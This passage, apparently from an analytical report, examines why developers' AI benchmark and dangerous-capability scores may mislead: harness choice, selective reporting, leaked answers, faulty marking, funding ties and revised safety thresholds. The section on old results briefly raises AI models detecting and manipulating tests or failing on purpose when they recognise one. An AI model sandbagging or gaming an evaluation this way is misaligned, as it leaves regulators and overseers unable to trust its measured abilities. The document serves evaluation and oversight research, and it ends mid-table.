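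There is much less evidence that disclosing an interest helps when nothing else changes. TranspariMED notes that journals often fail to enforce their own rules on declaring the sponsor's role. Even when authors comply, the information may not help a reader choose between studies. Every later heart trial with a disclosure section listed at least one author with a consulting tie to industry. After the Monsanto email became public in 2017, researchers and policymakers kept citing the Williams review without criticism. Disclosure is still useful to anyone studying the problem, since Lundh and his colleagues could not have sorted trials by sponsor without it.

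None of these remedies changes who pays the tester, although an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did. The remedies also depend on an authority that can enforce them. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the company departs from its protocol, but a developer that voluntarily files a plan and then departs from it risks only embarrassment.

Registration would also be easier to cheat in AI. Marlow's engineers could run the break-in test privately in an afternoon, look at the score and register it the next morning, whereas a drug company can hardly run a secret trial on several hundred patients to find out whether the real one will succeed. For registration to work as well as it seems to in medicine, the regulator would have to withhold the tasks until Marlow had registered its plan.

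## Developers' scores compared with outside re-runs

Turner and colleagues learned most from comparing two accounts of the same drug trials. The nearest equivalent in AI is to compare a developer's score for a model with someone else's score for it on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that such pairs are rare. This section covers a few selected cases, several of which became news because the scores disagreed. They can show what causes a gap, but not how big the average gap is or how often an outside test confirms a developer's score.

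### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own test of the public o3, which scored about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the discrepancy as a reason to examine AI benchmarks closely.

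OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, although the 25% got the attention, so the discrepancy doesn't mean that OpenAI made up its score. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* describes several differences between the two tests. Epoch said OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while its own test had 290. ARC Prize, a foundation that had tested o3 before its release, said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. Every version on sale also used less computing than the one ARC Prize had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the public model for speed and everyday use.

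The change in the problem set can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems include those 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the others would still score 16%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model version and the computing budget, but readers can't separate their effects using the published figures.

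OpenAI's choice of which figure to headline also contributed to the difference. The 25% was what OpenAI could get from o3 with a lot of computing, and the 10% was roughly what customers could get from the version they could buy. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities would need the higher figure too, because a developer can later sell the more powerful version and thieves might steal it.

### Who could see the answers

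When OpenAI announced its record, the public learned that the company had helped fund the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

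Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. Many mathematicians who wrote problems did not know these details, although the agreement allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

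None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. But Epoch's re-run couldn't rule it out, because a model that had learned the answers would do better on both tests. OpenAI could also have gained an advantage without such training, for instance by using the problems to decide which version of a model to announce. An outside re-run is therefore a poor check on contamination unless it uses different problems.

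The 50 withheld solutions provide a better check. If a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, but far fewer of the other 50, and the two sets are equally difficult, prior access to the solutions is a likely reason. With only 50 problems, though, the difference would have to be about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI also receives the text of these 50 problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

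Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) shows that by April 2026, Epoch had disclosed in the notes to its scores that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to part of it. Unless it says otherwise, Epoch reports scores on private problems, with 290 in the main set and 48 in Tier 4, the hardest set. These problems are private in the sense that the public can't see them, but OpenAI may still have some of them.

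This matters for newer models too. OpenAI claims in its launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on Tier 4. Readers would learn more from separate scores for the problems OpenAI can and can't see than from a notice about funding.

### One model on two harnesses

OpenAI complained that an outside test on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 made its model look too weak. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, used a plain harness to compare models from different companies fairly.

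OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise older material, as its own products do. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

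OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize has since run a similar comparison itself. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives Astra's scores on games that are not fully public. ARC Prize used its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and its Provider Adapter harness, which adds the memory features OpenAI designed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
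|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness caused the gap. ARC Prize ran all these tests, so a difference between testers can't explain it. At maximum reasoning effort, the scores were 62.7% on one harness and 98.6% on the other, a gap of about 36 points. People usually compare 62.7% with 99.9%, the best score on each harness, but those runs used different levels of reasoning effort. A bigger budget can't explain the gap either, because the 98.6% run cost about $17,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

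OpenAI's launch announcement used the 99.9% score. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still a very large gain, but a reader who saw only the comparison with 99.9% would credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness.

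ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores because the Standard score compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score shows what a model can do with its developer's own features. OpenAI recommends its own settings even for comparing models, saying they match real use. This makes sense for a customer choosing a product, but if each model runs with different software, the comparison no longer measures the models alone.

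The higher score matters more for a danger threshold, because an attacker will use whichever harness works best. If Marlow had tested Marlow 4 only on a plain harness that erased the model's reasoning after each step, a result of three break-ins out of 20 would be weak evidence of what a determined criminal could achieve with it.

### Scores for a company's own model

Most gaps are smaller than these. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that test whether a model can complete technical work by typing commands into a computer. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it reported 66.4% for its own model and 57.9% for Astra, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks many developers' models, had measured Astra at 59.1% earlier that month. Later in September, Journal du Net's *Code,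 bureautique, recherche* gave Artificial Analysis's scores as 59.6% for both models.

Anthropic's figure for its rival, Astra, was therefore within two points of the outside result. Its figure for its own model was nearly seven points above the outside one, which accounts for most of the 8.5-point lead that disappears in Artificial Analysis's test.

The cause is less clear than in the ARC-AGI-3 case. Seven points is four or five tasks out of 66, so chance could explain some of the gap, even though Artificial Analysis runs every task three times and averages the results. Differences in harness or settings could also have contributed, and scores on the older version 2.1 suggest how much these can matter. The table compares developers' figures for their own models, from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), with other published figures for the same models.

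| Model | Developer's own figure | Another published figure | Source of the other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 83.4% | Terminal-Bench leaderboard |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.4% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% | OpenAI |

The developer's own figure is higher in all four rows, by one to five points. A change of harness alone can produce a gap of that size. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding software, and 78.2% with Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers. Fable 5 scored 83.1% with Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% with Terminus 2. Each of these scores has a margin of about two points either way.

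Anthropic's higher figures came from a harness called mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 4.8 scored only 78.9% on the leaderboard with Anthropic's own Claude Code, so a model does not necessarily do best in its developer's software. Anthropic may have found better settings, or it may have reported whichever harness gave the best result. The difference matters because good settings reveal real ability, while picking the best of several noisy scores adds some luck to the result.

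Scoring can change a result too. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a newer version, 4.1, with the same 66 tasks but updated verifiers, the programs that decide whether a model has succeeded. Two people could run the same model in the same way and publish different scores if one used the older verifiers.

### Choosing among private variants

Selection can distort a score even when the developer doesn't run the test. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by having visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. The paper names Meta, Google and Amazon as key beneficiaries during the period it covers.

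The advantage comes from taking the highest of several uncertain scores. Suppose a company submits ten variants whose scores scatter around the same mean, with a standard deviation of 65 points. The best of the ten will, on average, score about 100 points above that mean. The spread in this example is invented, but in the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten variants also raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, instead of half.

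The best defence of private testing is that it helps a company find out which variant people like. If one variant is better and the company releases it, users benefit, and its high score is largely deserved. But if the variants are equally good, the highest score reflects luck in which questions and voters each one got. The researchers tested this by putting several private variants on the real site. They found that a company could gain an advantage even when the underlying models were identical or only slightly different, so at least part of the gain doesn't come from having a better model.

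The Bradley-Terry model, which the site uses to turn votes into scores, assumes that its results are an unbiased sample, so it can't correct for those a company has withdrawn. Like the regulator who sees one pass from Marlow, a reader doesn't know how many versions the developer tried. An outside organisation calculates the score from thousands of strangers' votes, but the developer still decides whether the public sees it.

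### Skill at getting the best from a model

The best argument for trusting developers' own tests is that developers know how to draw out their models' abilities. They trained the model and know which software it works well with, while an outsider may use a generic harness and mistake the harness's limits for the model's. OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 supports this argument. OpenAI says it traced a surprisingly low public score to a harness that dropped the model's reasoning, and that this was not the first such case. ARC Prize's runs of Astra also support the argument, because ARC Prize is an outsider and got near-perfect scores by using the developer's features.

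Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands is promoting its software, and the comparison is only fair if both scores come from the same games. Still, the result suggests that an outside group with the right tools can get a much higher score from a model than a standard test does, so a developer's own best effort may also fall short of what the model can do.

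A developer's skill is a better reason to trust its high scores than its low ones, because weak elicitation can explain a failure but not a success. A skilled tester is more likely to bring out an ability, and others can repeat the test with the same settings. When a score is low, the developer's skill makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it doesn't show that the developer tried to bring out the ability.

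OpenAI looked for faults in the ARC-AGI-3 harness because the low score puzzled it and it wanted its model to look capable. Marlow benefits from a low break-in score, so it has no similar reason to look for faults. The expertise that helps a developer raise a disappointing score would also help it recognise which settings keep a dangerous-capability score low, though none of the cases above shows a developer doing that.

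A calculation with invented numbers shows how effort can matter more than skill. Suppose that Marlow would pass 5% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones if it tried its hardest, but 60% of dangerous models and all safe ones if it made little effort. A regulator who thinks these two levels of effort equally likely should give Marlow's pass a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.325, or about 2.8. If the regulator initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was below the threshold, the pass should raise that to 73%.

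Suppose an outside evaluator always tries hard but knows the model less well, so it passes 20% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones. Its pass is 4.25 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, which raises the same even chance that the model is safe to 81%. The outsider is four times as likely as Marlow at its best to miss a dangerous ability, but its pass is better evidence because the regulator knows it tried hard. If the regulator were 90% sure that Marlow tried its hardest, the ratio for Marlow's pass would be about 7.8, making it the better evidence.

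Marlow could provide much of that confidence itself by rerunning the break-in test with its best harness and the larger budget it gave its sales benchmark. It could then give an outside evaluator the same harness and budget to repeat the test.

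## Whether tests made before the model deserve more trust

If Marlow reruns its break-in test with a better harness, it will get a better result, but at a later date, and Judge Kozinski preferred research that was older than the dispute. His preference is hard to apply to AI because an evaluation has three dates: when the tasks were written, when the passing score was set, and when the model was run. An expert witness often does all of this in one project, so a judge can ask a single question about timing. In AI, different people can do these steps years apart. Marlow's engineers ran the model only after the regulator asked, but an outside group might have published the 20 break-in tasks two years ago, and Marlow might have set its passing score last year.

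| What has the date | What an early date prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks | Writing tasks to suit this model or this dispute | The developer picks the most convenient of many old tests, or the questions leak |
| The pass mark | Moving the line after seeing the score | The wording is vague, or the developer runs the test badly |
| The result | Adjusting the harness or budget to suit the question | The developer files only its best old results, or the model has since changed |

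Kozinski cared mostly about when researchers did their work, which is closest to the date of the result. For AI, that is probably the least valuable of the three dates, because models change so fast. An early pass mark is more valuable because reading it doesn't help a model, though it can become outdated if the threat changes.

### Leaked questions and faulty marking

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had both problems. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 and used real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and the faulty code and writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model can't see. Many of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and released the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why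 the company stopped reporting scores on it.

One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem, trying different prompts over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem report for some of the problems. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its ID. This can happen without cheating, because the projects' code is public and many AI developers train on it.

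The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six percentage points to its score on a 500-problem test. For one of these problems, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem report didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. An experienced programmer might have remembered it too, so some of these successes may reflect useful knowledge.

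The other reason was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct fixes over details that didn't matter, such as the name of a function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem report didn't mention.

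OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed to solve, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that had never seen the fixes would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that accept bad fixes, since most of those tests would belong to problems that o3 solved.

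Leaks raise a score and faulty marking usually lowers it, but the two can combine. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but switching tests did not solve the marking problem. OpenAI later audited the new benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

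### Errors in a private test

Keeping questions secret protects them from leaks, but the questions can still contain mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right.

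Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 on 12 June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The o3 scores debated in 2025 came from the uncorrected version.

Errors like these could make a safety threshold impossible to reach. If the answer key were wrong on a third of the problems, even a perfect mathematician would score only about 67%. A developer that had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring 70% or higher would never have to add them.

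The errors were in the problems from the start, and a new benchmark may have just as many that nobody has found yet. Time and use help expose errors, but outsiders can't check questions they can't see, so secrecy may have delayed the discovery of these.

Correcting an old test also loses some of the benefit of its early date, because the people correcting it know how models have scored. If they check only the tasks that models failed, as OpenAI did, their corrections will mostly raise scores. Marlow could instead lower the score by looking for flaws only in the three break-ins that Marlow 4 completed. A fairer method is to check every task, or a random sample, and report scores on both the old and new versions. Epoch has kept the old version of FrontierMath available, which makes this comparison easier.

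### Old results and newer models

A score can be accurate and still be out of date. A regulator who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 would have badly underestimated GPT-6 Astra, even with the same harness.

Evidence that an older model could do something stays useful for longer than evidence that it couldn't. If last year's model could break into a company network, this year's probably can too, but the regulator learns little about this year's model from last year's failure. This is awkward for developers who want to show that a model is safe, because they need evidence of failure, which goes out of date faster.

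This problem is worst for slow tests. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial in biology and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies were finished. More frequent testing, however, can be less thorough. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company used to repeat its full assessment after three months of improvements to a model. It extended the interval to six months in 2024 because three months had left its teams too little time for thorough testing.

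A model might also behave differently if it recognises an old test. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, though it gives no example there. OpenAI's audit makes recognition plausible for public benchmarks, since a model that can recite a problem from its ID could presumably also tell that it was being tested. If the model then failed on purpose, the test's early date would not help the regulator.

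### New questions and an old method

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by settling the method early and keeping the questions away from the model until the test. The simplest way to do the latter is to write the questions privately. OpenAI recommends this, though it admits that it takes a lot of resources, and gives the example of GDPval, a benchmark for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. Private questions can also become less useful over time, since developers often receive the text during testing.

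Evaluators can also keep answers out of a model's training data by using questions that nobody can answer yet. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark consists of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI asks for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them, so the marking needs no human judgement. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems. Epoch AI reports that all the solutions came after the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model it had evaluated, so those models should not have learned a solution in training.

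This is a strong defence against contamination, but it has limits. Epoch had AI translate 18 of the problems into Lean and warns that the translations may contain mistakes, so a model could get credit for proving the wrong statement. A solved problem is also much less useful for testing later models, which may have read the solution.

Few dangerous abilities can be tested with famous unsolved problems, but a regulator could apply the same idea to Marlow. It could publish the pass mark and the rules for building the simulated networks now, then have a contractor build 20 new networks after Marlow has finished training its model. Marlow couldn't train on the new networks, and the regulator couldn't change the rules in response to the score. The new networks might be harder than the old ones, so the regulator should also have an older model try both sets to compare their difficulty.

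Evaluators also need to avoid testing a claim on the same data that suggested it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) shows how to do this with an invented law firm considering an AI research assistant. The firm develops its prompts and marking rules on old client files, then tests the assistant on later, unused files. Before anyone sees the assistant's memos, two lawyers list the legal authorities each memo must cite.

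The firm also fixes its pass rule before opening the later files. After a lawyer reviews the memos, the firm must be 95% confident that fewer than 3% have a serious defect, and no memo may contain a citation that can't be traced to a source.

Reynolds's made-up results show why the firm has to fix its rule before it sees the data. On one type of question, one of 200 reviewed memos was defective, so the upper limit on the defect rate was 2.35%, which passed. When the search results included irrelevant cases, two of 200 were defective and the upper limit was 3.11%. Under the rule, that is neither a pass nor a failure, and the firm needs more cases to settle the matter. Without a fixed rule, the firm might be tempted to call it a pass, since two in 200 looks good. It could raise its threshold to 3.5%, or combine the two sets of memos, which would bring the upper limit down to about 1.9%.

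A similar rule would be stricter than Marlow's. Marlow counts nine break-ins out of 20 as a pass, but a model that succeeds half the time will often score nine or lower by luck. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below half, the regulator would need to see no more than five break-ins. Marlow's reported score of three would still pass, if the test was fair.

Reynolds acknowledges that people still have choices to make after fixing a rule, such as whether a borderline citation counts as a defect.

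### Safety frameworks as pass marks

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance what abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. A framework can work like the registered protocol of a drug trial, but only if its promises are specific enough for readers to compare with the developer's later decisions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them, so a company can reinterpret such a word after seeing a test result without changing its framework. The scores involve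 judgement, and AI companies may reasonably object to the comparison with nuclear power.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. They argue that an explicit limit makes such weakening visible. That visibility may be the main benefit of a voluntary pass mark, since the developer can always change it.

### Anthropic's revised thresholds

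In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which paired levels of ability with the safeguards each would require. From October 2024, the company still set ability thresholds in advance but no longer specified which tests would decide whether a model had reached one. Its staff instead had to make a case that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

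The revision of February 2026 changed the thresholds too. The old policy had one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and a higher one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the new policy has only the higher one, which a model reaches if it could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model reached the lower threshold, it would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

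Anthropic no longer commits to pausing whenever it can't put adequate safeguards in place. It would still delay a highly capable model in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on its models' risks.

Anthropic says it made the revision partly because the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It also says that governments have acted slowly and that one company may be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Finally, it argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

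The ambiguity is a good reason to improve the tests but a weaker reason to remove a threshold. Anthropic itself has handled it another way, by adding the safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

A better argument for the change is about incentives. Williams and Freund report that reaching a higher threshold under the old policy could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. A strict threshold can therefore make a developer's own results less trustworthy, because the developer has more to lose from a high score. Anthropic may report its models' abilities more candidly now that less depends on the results. But having someone else run the tests would also reduce the problem, without giving up the threshold.

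Anthropic says it made the change before reaching the higher levels, so it was not excusing a model that had already crossed them. It also says that its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds, so it chose the new ones with some knowledge of what its models could do. This does not show that it moved a threshold to get a particular model through. But a report from Anthropic that a model is below its threshold for AI research is now less reassuring, because the model could still be above the old, lower threshold.

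Changing a threshold does not change the score. If Marlow 4 had completed 11 break-ins and Marlow had then raised its threshold from 10 to 12, the regulator could still see that the model had completed 11. The harm would come if Marlow reported only that its model had passed. A developer that revises a threshold should therefore publish the underlying results and, for at least the next few models, report whether each crosses the old threshold as well as the new one.

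Readers can do some of this themselves, because Anthropic keeps earlier versions of its policy online and marks the changes in most of the recent ones, though not in the February rewrite. They will need to keep checking, since Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

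## Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

A developer with a lot to lose from a high score can have an outside evaluator run the test, but that helps only if the evaluator has less to lose. Readers usually check who paid, but they should also check who chose the evaluator and whether it hopes for more work, because any one of these can influence a result on its own.

Suppose Marlow hires a testing firm for a fixed fee and pays in advance. The fee can't reward a pass, but the firm may still want to please Marlow so that it is hired to test the next model, Marlow 5. A company can also pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and send that firm the bill. A nonprofit that takes no fee may still need Marlow's permission to test the next model before release.

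Credit ratings show how the prospect of future work can influence an evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

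### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these arrangements comes from the article's own experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to file a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, which measured the factory's pollution on three visits and reported the results to the factory and the state regulator.

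Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), well below the cost of taking the measurements. This suggests that some auditors weren't taking them, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

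Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of auditor** | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| **Payment** | The factory paid, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
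| **Re-checks** | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| **Accuracy pay** | None | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely they matched the re-checks |

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some of the factories that were under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

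The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. If the colleges were always right and auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, auditors under the old system passed about 65% of the readings that were really over the limit, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Under the new system they passed about 14%, and the ratio was about 7. From even odds, a pass would raise the probability that a reading was within the limit to about 61% under the old system and 88% under the new one.

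Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the factories under the new one. The improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This supports discounting a result because of the conditions that produced it, even if the reader thinks the evaluator is honest.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the drop, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It often threatened to close factories that exceeded a limit tenfold, or cut off their power, but seldom did either to those slightly over. An accurate test of Marlow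 4 would likewise change little if nobody acted on the result.

### Why no single change gets the credit

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much any one change achieved. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some might not have worked alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings. If factories had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would have kept winning business. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little to take measurements would still have had a reason to skip them.

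Accuracy pay began only in the second year. Reported pollution at factories in the new system then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the others, which suggests that accuracy pay helped, but only if nothing else changed at the same time. The evidence that re-checks helped is weaker. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately after the colleges had re-checked one of their clients.

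An AI scheme that copies only the central payment therefore can't be expected to produce the same 80% reduction. The old system already had certified auditors and compulsory rotation, two safeguards that people often propose for AI, yet auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings.

The re-checks would also be harder to reproduce in AI evaluation. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. A second AI evaluator would need the same version of the model and a similar computing budget, and it might share a fault with the first. A bonus for agreeing with the re-check could make this worse, because an evaluator could earn it by copying the checker's usual harness. The gain may also be smaller in AI, because many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up their readings and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators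 do.

### How AI evaluators get their money

METR comes closest to refusing developers' money. According to its website in November 2026, most of its income comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free computing, in the form of tokens, from the companies whose models it tests.

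Free tokens create less of a conflict of interest than a fee, because METR can't spend them on salaries. But a developer can stop supplying them. In their study of evaluator independence, Adan and colleagues therefore treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, and credits from a provider as only partly under its control. They also cite researchers who argue that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them.

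Donors can have views too. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, so a developer might suspect it of preferring alarming results. However, METR more than halved its first estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities, which counts against that suspicion.

Other evaluators work for pay. In September 2026 Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice whose staff would work inside AI companies. The arrangement has already raised questions about who controls publication. A large consultancy may depend less on one client than a small testing firm does, but it may also hope to sell that client other services. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts,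 and overlooked signs of fraud.

Government institutes are publicly funded, so a developer can't cut their budgets. They may still need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and a new government can change their priorities.

Individual evaluators can have conflicts even if their employer has none. Koivula and Tlaie note that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and may own shares that they can't sell for some time. Others may hope for a job at a company they are testing. Selling the shares or standing aside can solve the first problem, but the second seems hard to solve without a ban on taking such jobs for a few years.

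### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to put questions they choose to the model, and ideally should be able to examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results, and be open about their methods. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the standard also calls for evaluators to stand aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company.

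These conditions would resolve many of the regulator's questions about Marlow. If an evaluator had tested Marlow 4 under AEF-1, the regulator would know that Marlow hadn't dictated the harness or the wording of the report. But the conditions mostly apply after somebody has picked the evaluator. Marlow could interview five firms that all meet the standard and hire the one with the most lenient record.

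An evaluator can't meet the AEF-1 standard alone. SecureBio says that in every assessment it follows principles that expand on AEF-1, but it got far less time with OpenAI's Astra than AEF-1 says is often necessary.

### Who must be independent of whom

Laws and voluntary codes increasingly call for independent evaluators, but they mean different things by "independent". The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The American measures in the table all date from 2026, and the details of the state laws come from Kalkar and colleagues.

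| Measure | Must developers use an outside evaluator? | What it asks of the evaluator |
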